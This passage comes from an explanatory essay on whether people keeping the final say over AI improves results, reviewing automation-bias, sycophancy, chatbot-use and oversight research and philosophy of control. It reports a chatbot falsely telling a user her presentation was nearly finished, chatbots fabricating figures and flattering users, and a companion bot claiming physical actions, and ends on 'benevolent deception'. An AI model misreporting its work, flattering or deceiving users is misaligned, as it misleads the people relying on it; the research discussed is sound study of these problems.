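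In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) looked for both kinds of failure. In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They gave a first answer, usually received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

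In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. The researchers estimate that in rounds where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed 8.5% of their answers when told that the AI or analyst had been tested extensively, and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% of practice answers correct compared with 52% for the public, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

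Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these rounds, which would make this failure much more common than the other. That figure is almost certainly too high. The researchers counted a rejection whenever the advice was correct and the person kept their first answer. But they analysed about as many rounds as one would expect if they had included every easy round with AI advice, even when the advice matched that answer. Many of the apparent rejections must therefore come from people who were already right. The experiment shows that the cadets resisted bad advice better, but not how often either group rejected good advice that they needed.

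Rejecting correct information can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Helping people tell good advice from bad

One popular remedy is to have people answer before they see the AI's advice, so that they have thought about the question and can compare the advice with their own answer. In Dolan's article, Shaw recommends this to people who want to protect their skills or critical thinking. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance on the AI.

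Spillner and colleagues tested the idea again in the experiment described earlier. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw each student's grades and background, and a prediction from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of the 15. About half of the participants had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's.

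Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice accepted its wrong predictions significantly more often, so there was no evidence that answering first reduced over-reliance. Their initial answers were right 67% of the time. Across all participants, final answers were right 73% of the time, the same as the AI's, so keeping the final say did not improve on the AI's accuracy.

It isn't clear why this result differs from the earlier one. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case became more open to the advice. The scenario was imaginary, with no reward for accuracy, and the result on over-reliance depends on only four students' records. Still, designers shouldn't assume that asking people to answer first will make them more critical.

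The evidence on explanations is also mixed. In the 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, working with AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI explained its answers, but the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways that affected the results.

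General training in AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong suggestions in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received only unaltered suggestions. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

People would have fewer errors to catch if AI systems declined to answer when they lacked the knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share it answers wrongly instead of declining.

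This rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and a model that knows more has fewer of them, so it is not an overall error rate. But it affects how much checking is left to the user. Suppose two models each fail to answer 100 questions correctly, and one gives a wrong answer to 60 of them and the other to only five. The first model's user would have to detect 60 wrong answers, and the second's only five. The second model would have declined to answer the other 95 questions, so its user would know to look elsewhere.

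### Better results in breast screening

Some people have kept the final say and achieved better results with AI, most notably in a large Swedish trial of breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to standard screening or screening with AI support.

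Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes an AI that gave each woman's mammograms a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read them. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. Sánchez notes that a clinician remained responsible for the final decision.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. Doctors diagnosed 82 cancers between screening rounds in the AI group and 93 in the standard screening group. That difference could be due to chance, but Gommers and colleagues concluded from the result that AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University.

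The trial compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who did not. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists' disagreements with the AI made the results better or worse. Its result matches the more favourable part of the pooled evidence, which is that people do better with AI than without it.

The division of work may have contributed to the trial's success. The radiologists kept the decision about each woman but let the AI determine how many radiologists read her mammograms. The AI's advice was also easy to check. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can quickly inspect a marked area, whereas checking a full diagnosis in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. This difference would explain why AI helped in this trial but not in the GPT-4 trial, though neither trial tested the idea.

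Relying on a successful AI system may also weaken the skills that make the final say useful. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before AI came into routine use at their centres and in 22.4% afterwards. Each period lasted only three months, and the patients may have differed. But if relying on AI does weaken people's skills, they will correct fewer of its errors over time, even if they keep the right to overrule it.

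### When the law requires a person to oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The original law set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

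The duty guarantees that somebody can overrule the AI, but not that they will do so at the right moments. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring oversight can therefore do harm. Officials can make a flawed system look acceptable by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes, and when something goes wrong, the blame may fall on that person instead of on those who chose the system.

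Green proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The failures described above support Green's doubts about individual overseers, and even careful overseers can't see some flaws. Sánchez describes a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against more than 38,000 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors could ignore any alert, but because they saw alerts one patient at a time, they couldn't easily tell how badly the system performed overall.

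Green's argument is a stronger objection to treating oversight as proof that a system is safe than to having oversight at all. The breast-screening trial provides the kind of evidence he asks for, because researchers tested the radiologists and the AI together. Defenders of oversight also reply that it gives people affected by a decision someone to hold accountable, a benefit that doesn't depend on how many errors the overseer catches.

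Whether keeping the final say improves accuracy depends on the overseer having a fair chance to judge, and the law can put them in a difficult position. Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. The review repeats advice that doctors should record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and proposes testing the override rate as a safety measure. The rate alone would be hard to interpret, since a high one could mean either a bad system or bad overrides. But a hospital that compared those records with its patients' outcomes could count how many errors its doctors had corrected and how many they had introduced.

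## What keeps people using chatbots that make mistakes

Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer an angry email rarely has records to check its advice against, as a hospital does, although some mistakes are obvious. In the forecasting experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often refused to use it again. Many people have also seen chatbots make mistakes, sometimes bad ones, but still use them every day.

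To learn why people keep using chatbots that make mistakes, Beacock and colleagues studied how 51 people used AI in their daily lives between April and July 2025. Eighteen lived in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin, and most mainly used ChatGPT. Participants first recorded a diary of short videos about three good or bad experiences with AI. The researchers then interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours, and many participants showed the interviewer their recent chats. In each country, four participants also had a joint interview with a friend or relative, who might see their use of AI differently, and four had another interview online.

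### Five ways of feeling more capable

Participants most often reported that AI had made them better able to shape their own lives. Beacock and colleagues call this a gain in perceived agency and divide it into five kinds. People can feel this gain without having more control over the chatbot.

| Kind of agency | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental** | Get particular tasks done | Liam photographed a part of a broken door whose name he didn't know, and fixed the door. |
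| **Cognitive** | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar organised his thoughts in long conversations about philosophy. |
| **Affective** | Understand and manage emotions | Angela calmed down enough to judge a situation clearly. |
| **Relational** | Deal with other people | Teddy compared another person's personality profile with his own to prepare for an interview. |
| **Structural** | Find a way through institutions and complex systems | Koh, the parent of an autistic boy, learned enough to judge whether clinicians were any good. |

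Most people reported more than one kind of gain, and structural gains were the least common. Some thought their gains came from saving time. Valerie, who works in budgeting in Singapore, could now take two-hour lunches with her colleagues. Others thought their gains came from confidence. Sheilagh, an early-career musician, felt that her chatbot reminded her of her good qualities and gave her the reassurance she needed.

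### The presentation that never arrived

Rhonda, an American business owner in her thirties, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors at short notice. She checked on it several times, and each time it said the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, the chatbot had still produced nothing, and she had to make the presentation herself.

Rhonda was angry but kept using AI. She weighed the failure against everything she believed it had done for her, including helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. She estimated that she had gone from fulfilling 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

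Other participants also shrugged off serious mistakes. Sal, a medical student, asked for investment advice and found out only after a long exchange that the chatbot had made up a key figure. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he told the researchers. Dagmar, a lawyer in Berlin, used chatbots for translation at work although she found it hard to tell their wrong answers from their right ones.

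This behaviour doesn't fit a theory of trust from the 1980s, in which people gradually come to trust a machine as it performs well and withdraw their trust when it fails. Beacock and colleagues saw enthusiasm surge early and persist despite mistakes. They propose that chatbot users are mainly judging themselves, not the machine. On this view, users care less about whether the chatbot is reliable than about how it makes them feel about what they can do, and whether that feeling is worth having.

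### Who feels the gain most

The gains varied widely, and some participants felt none. Beacock and colleagues trace part of the difference to situational stability, or how predictable a person's daily life is given their money, housing, safety and support from others. People with less stable lives tended to use chatbots for more things, including intimate problems, and reported the largest gains.

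Angela, in New York, was juggling several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She called her chatbot her nutritionist, adviser and big sister, and credited it with helping her reverse prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with many friends and interests, used AI mostly for lesson planning, paperwork and looking things up. People in his position felt more efficient but seldom felt that AI had changed what they could become.

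The other influence was internal conviction, meaning confidence in one's abilities and judgement and a clear idea of what one wants. People with little of it tended to take the chatbot's performance as a reflection on themselves. Lila used ChatGPT to revise her work emails over and over, got stuck, and then blamed herself for wasting time. She believed that it would always write better than she could. Teddy, a confident salesman who had built his own AI tools, switched to DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck and got his answer at once.

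### Judging oneself or judging the machine

Teddy's switch doesn't fit easily with the idea that users judge themselves and not the machine, because he left ChatGPT after deciding it wasn't good enough. He also told the researchers that a small chance of a wrong answer was worth the risk if little depended on it, which is a judgement about reliability. Isaac, who worked in the semiconductor industry in Singapore, doesn't fit easily either. He often used AI to look things up but didn't feel any more capable for it, so something else must have kept him using it.

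Usefulness alone could explain much of why people keep using chatbots that make mistakes. Suppose a chatbot saves somebody half an hour on nine tasks out of ten and wastes two hours on the tenth. The person is still two and a half hours ahead, and would be sensible to keep using it even if they cared only about time. Rhonda might have kept using AI for a similar reason. To show that feeling capable matters separately, researchers would have to compare chatbots that are equally useful but leave people feeling more or less capable, which interviews can't do.

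The choice of participants also limits what we can learn from the study about errors. If a chatbot badly fails 100 people and 70 give up on it, a researcher who recruits daily users will meet only the other 30, who will all truthfully report that the mistake didn't drive them away. Beacock and colleagues recruited daily users because they wanted to study the effects of long use, so they could not learn how many people errors had driven away. The 51 participants also seem to include the friends and relatives from the joint interviews, who may not have used chatbots every day.

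The interviews also cannot show that feeling capable causes people to use AI more. Heavy users might feel capable because they have had more practice, or might describe their habit in flattering terms when a researcher asks. The link with unstable lives is also uncertain, since people in trouble have more problems to bring to a chatbot and more room for improvement.

Google paid for the research, employed several of the researchers and makes Gemini, one of the chatbots that participants used. A finding that customers forgive mistakes is convenient for the company. But the paper also reports that most participants were sceptical about AI's effects on society, and that they generally did not feel it gave them more influence over the labour market, government or technology itself.

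Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and unrepresentative, that they collected their data before AI agents were widespread, and that their methods can't establish causes with certainty. They also warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may weaken people's abilities later. Some participants feared this too. Travis, who was pleased with how AI helped him analyse data, had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb".

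People can improve with an AI tool and still overestimate how much they have improved. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes research in which people using AI tools such as ChatGPT scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone, but significantly overestimated how well they had done. Rhonda's move from 60% to 80% might likewise be partly real and partly exaggerated, and she has no way to measure either part.

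### Conversations that could lead people astray

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. The team, mainly from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, considered a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

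This definition leaves out some common worries. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but isn't disempowered in this sense. Taking advice doesn't count either, unless it leads a person to believe something false or act against their own values. The definition also doesn't depend on how capable a person feels, so someone could feel they had gained a lot of agency while a chatbot was disempowering them.

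A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated this potential in each relevant conversation, from none to severe. For instance, the potential for distorted beliefs was mild if the chatbot failed to correct a mistaken statistic and severe if it confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of people's ratings, which is good enough for a rough picture but not for exact rates.

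Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. It was also more common among users who seemed more vulnerable, which is a reason to be cautious about the large gains that people with unstable lives reported to Beacock and colleagues.

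Some transcripts contained signs that harm had already happened. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that the chatbot drafted, and regretted it immediately because the words didn't feel like theirs. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

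Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the risk was to people's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they seemed to have made judgements or taken actions that weren't truly their own. One interpretation is that people mark a chatbot down only for harm they notice. However, the researchers often identified the second group by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected.

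The ratings have other weaknesses. They apply to whole conversations, only some users give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. They show that a company couldn't rely on thumbs up to detect when users were being misled, but they can't show that people want to be misled.

The same conversation could count as a benefit in one of these studies and a danger in the other. Angela and Sarah, another participant in Beacock and colleagues' study, thought AI had helped them leave their partners, and saw this as a benefit. Sharma and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a chatbot labels a user's partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave. Which description is right depends on what the user wanted and what the partner was like, and neither team could check the latter.

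### Answers that please

The most common way Claude risked distorting people's beliefs was by agreeing with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. It is the reverse of cognitive surrender, in which people adopt the AI's answer.

In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites that survey and tests whether people's ratings match it, using four versions of the same AI model. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. Another was told to be mildly agreeable, a third to be strongly agreeable, and the fourth had no special instructions.

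The researchers first tested the versions without human users. When a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 people used one for feedback on emails they were writing.

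People rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. Extra flattery brought no significant benefit, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with people so often. The version people used didn't significantly affect the quality of their finished emails or how often they changed their opinions. But people who discussed policy with the objective version were more likely than those who used the ordinary one to become less confident in their views.

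The experiment is better evidence that approval is a poor guide to accuracy than that people don't care about accuracy. Its participants did not knowingly choose wrong answers over right ones, because whether a four-day week should be standard has no agreed answer, and the accuracy scores came from separate tests. They may have disliked being contradicted.

Flattery can change how people see themselves as well as the chatbot. In research by Rathje and colleagues, people who had talked briefly with an agreeable chatbot rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic. If users keep a chatbot because of how it makes them feel about their abilities, praise alone could be enough to keep them using it. Sheilagh might well have deserved reassurance, but undeserved reassurance could have felt much the same.

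*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied advice about personal conflicts. People who received sycophantic advice were less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the AI more, thought its answers were better and were more likely to want to use it again. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason.

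### Becoming surer without learning anything

A chatbot can mislead people by choosing examples that fit what they already think, even if it doesn't flatter them or state anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out how this could mislead even a perfectly logical person. In their experiment, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to find the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

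Suppose people think these two rules are equally likely, and that one in ten random sets of even numbers happens to go up by two. Somebody guesses the narrower rule, and the chatbot responds with 8, 10, 12 because it fits the guess. If the person assumes that the rule itself produced this example, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, raises their confidence in the narrower rule from 50% to

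0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

Another such example raises it to 99%. Yet the person has learned nothing, because the chatbot would have chosen examples that went up by two whatever the true rule was. A random example such as 14, 2, 8 would have ruled out the narrower guess.

Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average, a population of people in this position makes no progress toward the truth. Suppose 50 people guess the narrower rule and 50 guess the broader one, and each then sees one example chosen to fit their guess. All of the first 50 become 91% sure of the narrower rule. Of the other 50, five happen to see numbers that go up by two and also become 91% sure of it, while 45 see numbers that rule it out. Most people are now much more certain, but the average belief in the narrower rule across all 100 is still 50%.

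In the experiment, 557 people talked to a chatbot for three rounds. In each round they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how sure they were. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences after the first.

| The chatbot's instructions | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random even numbers, whatever the person guessed | 29.5% |
| Show even numbers that break the person's rule | 14.1% |
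| Praise the person, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% |
| Show even numbers that fit the person's rule | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

People using the ordinary chatbot were a fifth as likely to find the rule as people who saw random examples. The ordinary chatbot also raised their confidence about as much as the chatbot that deliberately confirmed their guesses. Praise probably wasn't the main problem, since people who received it found the rule at least as often as people using the ordinary chatbot.

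When a chatbot fits its examples to a person's guess, the person influences those examples without noticing, like the grocer whose half-price bread pushes up the next forecast. Both would do better if they knew how much they were affecting the result. People in the puzzle saw only what the chatbot showed them, though, and the problem is easier to escape in real life because people can usually look for evidence elsewhere.

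### Who leads the conversation

An agreeable chatbot appears to let the user lead, but others steer the conversation. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) asked 22 adults to chat over about a month with Day, a companion chatbot they had built. Participants knew that Day was an AI, but not that it followed one of two strategies, either pursuing a subject in depth or getting "bored" and moving on to another. Eighteen participants encountered both. Afterwards, the researchers went through each person's chats with them, then revealed the strategies, the psychological profile the system had built of that person, and its goals for future conversations.

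Half the participants had sometimes felt that Day had its own agenda, mostly because it asked so many questions. One felt dragged along at its pace, with no time to pause. Others took back the lead by ignoring its questions and asking their own, or by ending the chat. Some enjoyed being steered. One woman liked that Day changed the subject when she complained, because ChatGPT would just agree with her and she would "continue to spiral". Letting Day steer the conversation may have given her more control over her mood.

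Some participants also thought they had influenced Day when they had not. One believed it had learned not to dig deeper, but had been talking to the version that never dug deeper. Three laughed at themselves for changing their behaviour to influence Day. They had made the same mistake as people who credit a random slider with sorting their feed. Day did respond to people in other ways, such as by matching their tone, and even after learning how it worked, 16 of the 22 participants still thought it had adapted to them.

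Participants reacted differently to the revelation. One now saw Day as the "mastermind" of their conversations. Another thought it didn't matter, because nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. A third would rather not have known, because they feared they would constantly look for the hooks. Twelve wanted their own settings, such as a way to stop Day from probing when they were tired.

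Being steered evidently didn't drive people away, since they chatted for 3.4 hours on average when the study required only 40 minutes. But they were paid, mostly in their twenties, and recruited through the researchers' and participants' personal contacts, so they may have been unusually patient. Even people who enjoy a chatbot's company can mind when it says something they know is untrue. Yun and colleagues report that five participants objected when Day described doing physical things, such as making coffee, and that such claims often damaged trust.

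### Editing and rejecting what AI produces

At work, people can keep more control by editing or rejecting AI output. Baldeo (2026) surveyed 1,923 working adults in fields such as technology, finance and healthcare, according to AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence*. People who relied more on generative AI tended to be less confident. This fits the idea that editing or rejecting AI output helps people stay confident in their own thinking.

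The survey shows only a correlation, however, so the influence could run the other way. Lila deferred to ChatGPT because she already doubted herself, while Teddy trusted his own judgement enough to stop using it when it failed. Expertise could also explain the correlation, since people who know a subject well have more reason to be confident and can correct more mistakes. Baldeo recruited participants through LinkedIn, online forums and professional networks, so they may not resemble other workers. Baldeo's consultancy, ID Quotient Advisory Group, promoted the paper with the message that AI may help most as a "thought partner", and it may have a commercial interest in that advice.

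Penn State describes a study by Yidan Yin and others that links passive use of AI at work to a stronger feeling that the work is meaningless. The team also measured people's confidence that they could do a task without AI, which is closer than general confidence to what editing AI drafts might protect. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to edit AI drafts or accept them unchanged, and later ask everyone to work without AI. They would also need to grade the edited drafts, because people can become more confident while making a good draft worse.

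## Whether control is worth having when it does not improve accuracy

An office worker who edits a good AI draft until it is worse loses some quality but keeps a say in the work. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how valuable it is to have a say. The control premium doesn't establish that value, because people also pay for things they have little reason to want. Philosophers and psychologists have offered some reasons to value having control and others to value feeling in control.

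### The argument for a real say

The argument for having control runs as follows:

1. People have an interest in directing their own lives, on top of their interest in how well those lives turn out.
2. People direct their lives only if what they decide makes a difference to what happens.
3. So a real say is worth something to a person, even when it leads to no better result.

John Stuart Mill defended the first premise in *On Liberty* (1859). He accepted that custom is evidence about how to live and deserves some deference, but gave three reasons for not simply following it. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread that experience. The custom may be sound but wrong for this particular person. And even if the custom is sound and suits them, people who follow it only because it is the custom get no practice in judging or choosing. Mill thought these abilities,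 like muscles, improve only with use.

The same reasons apply to following an AI's recommendations. The worries about narrow experience and poor fit are worries about accuracy, so they fade as the AI gets better and learns more about its user. The worry about lack of practice remains even if the AI is always right. Mill granted that somebody might stay on a good path without using any judgement, but asked what would then be "his comparative worth as a human being". He also thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for machines in human form, even if the machines could build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers.

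A critic could reply that practice is valuable only because it leads to better decisions later. If so, Mill has shown only that control improves results in the long run. Mill answered that developed abilities are themselves part of a good life. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters will not accept this, and Mill gives them little reason to.

In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates three reasons for wanting a choice. A choice has predictive value because what people choose is often a good guide to what they will enjoy. It has demonstrative value because it expresses something about the person who makes it. It has symbolic value where people normally choose for themselves, because having no choice would suggest that somebody is less competent than others.

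| Value of choosing | Scanlon's example | A similar case with AI | If the AI would choose better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictive** | Ordering one's own meal, because one knows what one likes | Picking a film instead of letting the service start one | The reason disappears. |
| **Demonstrative** | Choosing an anniversary present for his wife, although she could pick one she would like better | Writing one's own wedding speech | The reason remains. |
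| **Symbolic** | Ordering for himself so that he need not admit in public how little he knows about food and wine | An experienced nurse deciding without software whose approval her colleagues don't need | The reason remains while other people still choose for themselves. |

Demonstrative and symbolic value give people a reason to want control even when it doesn't improve results. A husband who let an AI pick his wife's present might give her something she liked more, but the present would tell her less about him. Predictive value gives no such reason, because it consists of better results. Scanlon points out that it depends on the alternatives. In an exotic restaurant, he might get a meal he likes more if his sophisticated friends ordered for him.

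Choosing can also have negative value. Scanlon would rather not decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, because he doesn't want the result to look like his verdict on the two of them.

Even if both premises are true, the argument doesn't require people to make every decision themselves, since handing one over can be a way of directing one's life. The grocer who stops checking the bread orders to study for a qualification has made a bigger decision about their life than how many loaves to buy. The argument also leaves open how much a say is worth. Scanlon notes that people disagree sharply about this. Some drivers resent a seat-belt buzzer as an intrusion, while he considers the loss of control trivial. Rules that apply to many people therefore have to rely on rough standard values, which give great weight to choosing whom one lives with and much less to choosing what other people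 eat.

Finally, the argument is about having control, not feeling in control. By its standard, a slider that has no effect on the forecast is of no value to the grocer, even if they enjoy using it. A grocer who sells bread at half price without noticing that this changes the forecast is influencing the forecast but not directing it.

### The argument for the feeling

Feeling in control may be good for people even when they are mistaken. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, challenged the common view among psychologists that a healthy mind sees the world accurately. They argued that most people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control and expect too much of the future. In their view, these positive illusions help people be happy, care about others and work well.

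In one survey, people who reported a lot of control over their lives were more likely to call themselves happy. Other research compared children who felt they had mastered a task with children who felt helpless, although both groups had done equally well. The children who felt mastery remembered their successes better and, after a failure, looked for ways to overcome it. An illusion might even become partly true, because someone who overrates their chances keeps trying and will sometimes succeed where a realist would have given up.

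Most of this is evidence that it is useful to believe one has control, but not that it is useful to believe this falsely, and only the false belief needs a special defence. In one series of studies that Taylor and Brown cite, people with a strong desire for control persisted longer at a challenging task, but they also set themselves more realistic goals than others. Persistence can also waste effort if the task is impossible. Taylor and Brown acknowledged that the link between illusions and good moods was largely correlational, and that good moods might also cause illusions.

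*Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health?* (Colvin and Block, 1994) disputed the theory that they do. Taylor and Brown replied in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* (1994) that accuracy can't be essential for mental health, because most people have illusions and we would otherwise have to call them unhealthy. That shows at most that people can have illusions and be well, not that the illusions help. The debate ended without agreement. Block and Colvin wrote that nobody could reconcile the two interpretations and told readers to judge for themselves.

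Later research has weakened the theory's claim about control. Taylor and Brown had relied on findings that depressed people judge their control more accurately than others, which suggested that the illusion of control protects people. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* describes a meta-analysis by Moore and Fresco in which both groups overestimated their control, depressed people by 0.53 standard deviations and others by 0.60. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate the original finding in *Sadder ≠ Wiser* and could not. If depressed people have nearly the same illusion as everyone else, it is unlikely to be what keeps other people well. In Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, Moore says that people who want to make good choices need to know what they control and what they don't.

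The evidence on flattering views of oneself is more favourable. In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2019) combined 299 samples, with almost 127,000 people. People who thought too highly of themselves tended to be more satisfied with their lives and less depressed, though the effects on their relations with others were mixed. However, the blog Replication Index criticises this research for relying on people's ratings of themselves. Someone who rates themselves generously on everything will report both great talents and great happiness, whether or not one leads to the other. Overestimating one's intelligence also differs from believing that a button works, so the findings may not apply to feelings of control.

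Feeling in control probably does people some good, but there is little evidence that they benefit from feeling more in control than they are.

### The experience machine and the result machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone who plugged in would float in a tank while feeling that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. If only experiences matter, everyone should plug in, but Nozick thought most people would refuse, partly because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were. A placebo slider resembles this machine on a small scale, since it makes users feel that they are adjusting a feed when they are not.

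Nozick's *The Experience Machine* also describes a result machine, which produces in the real world whatever results a person would have produced. This is closer to an AI that acts on somebody's behalf. The results are real and just as good as the person's own, so only the person's part in them is missing. Nozick was most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us. Many people would use a result machine for the laundry but not for bringing up their children, which suggests that control has value beyond results in only some parts of life.

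Surveys offer Nozick only uncertain support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of the people Weijers asked were against plugging in, as were 71% of those who read a shorter version by Hindriks and Douven. But they may have refused because they distrusted the technology or preferred the life they already had. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, questioned whether such refusals show that people value reality at all.

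One way to find out is to reverse the story, so that a credible source tells you that you are already in an experience machine and offers you the chance to leave. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* reports that most people in such studies would stay. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, conclude that reversing the starting point greatly changes people's answers, although it should make no difference to somebody who cares only about contact with reality. Weijers tried to write a less biased version in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014). He and Nicholls argue that, with such versions, it is no longer true that the vast majority prefer reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replies to De Brigard and Weijers, so philosophers have not settled what the surveys show.

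People's answers about the experience machine may also matter less than they seem to. *Experience Machine* (2016), a review in *Philosophy Compass*, suggests that Nozick expected people who reflected on the machine to see for themselves that a good life includes some ability to connect with reality, and that his argument didn't depend on how many would refuse it. If so, people's first answers to a strange question would be weak evidence either way. Still, the reversed story shows that we shouldn't base the case for real control on the claim that almost nobody would accept a convincing imitation.

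### Deceiving people for their own good

In 2013 Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan defended some cases of "benevolent deception", in which a deceptive design is supposed to benefit the user as well as the developer. By the same reasoning, if a placebo control, such as a slider that does nothing, makes people feel better or persuades them to accept a good forecast they would otherwise reject, they gain something and apparently lose nothing.

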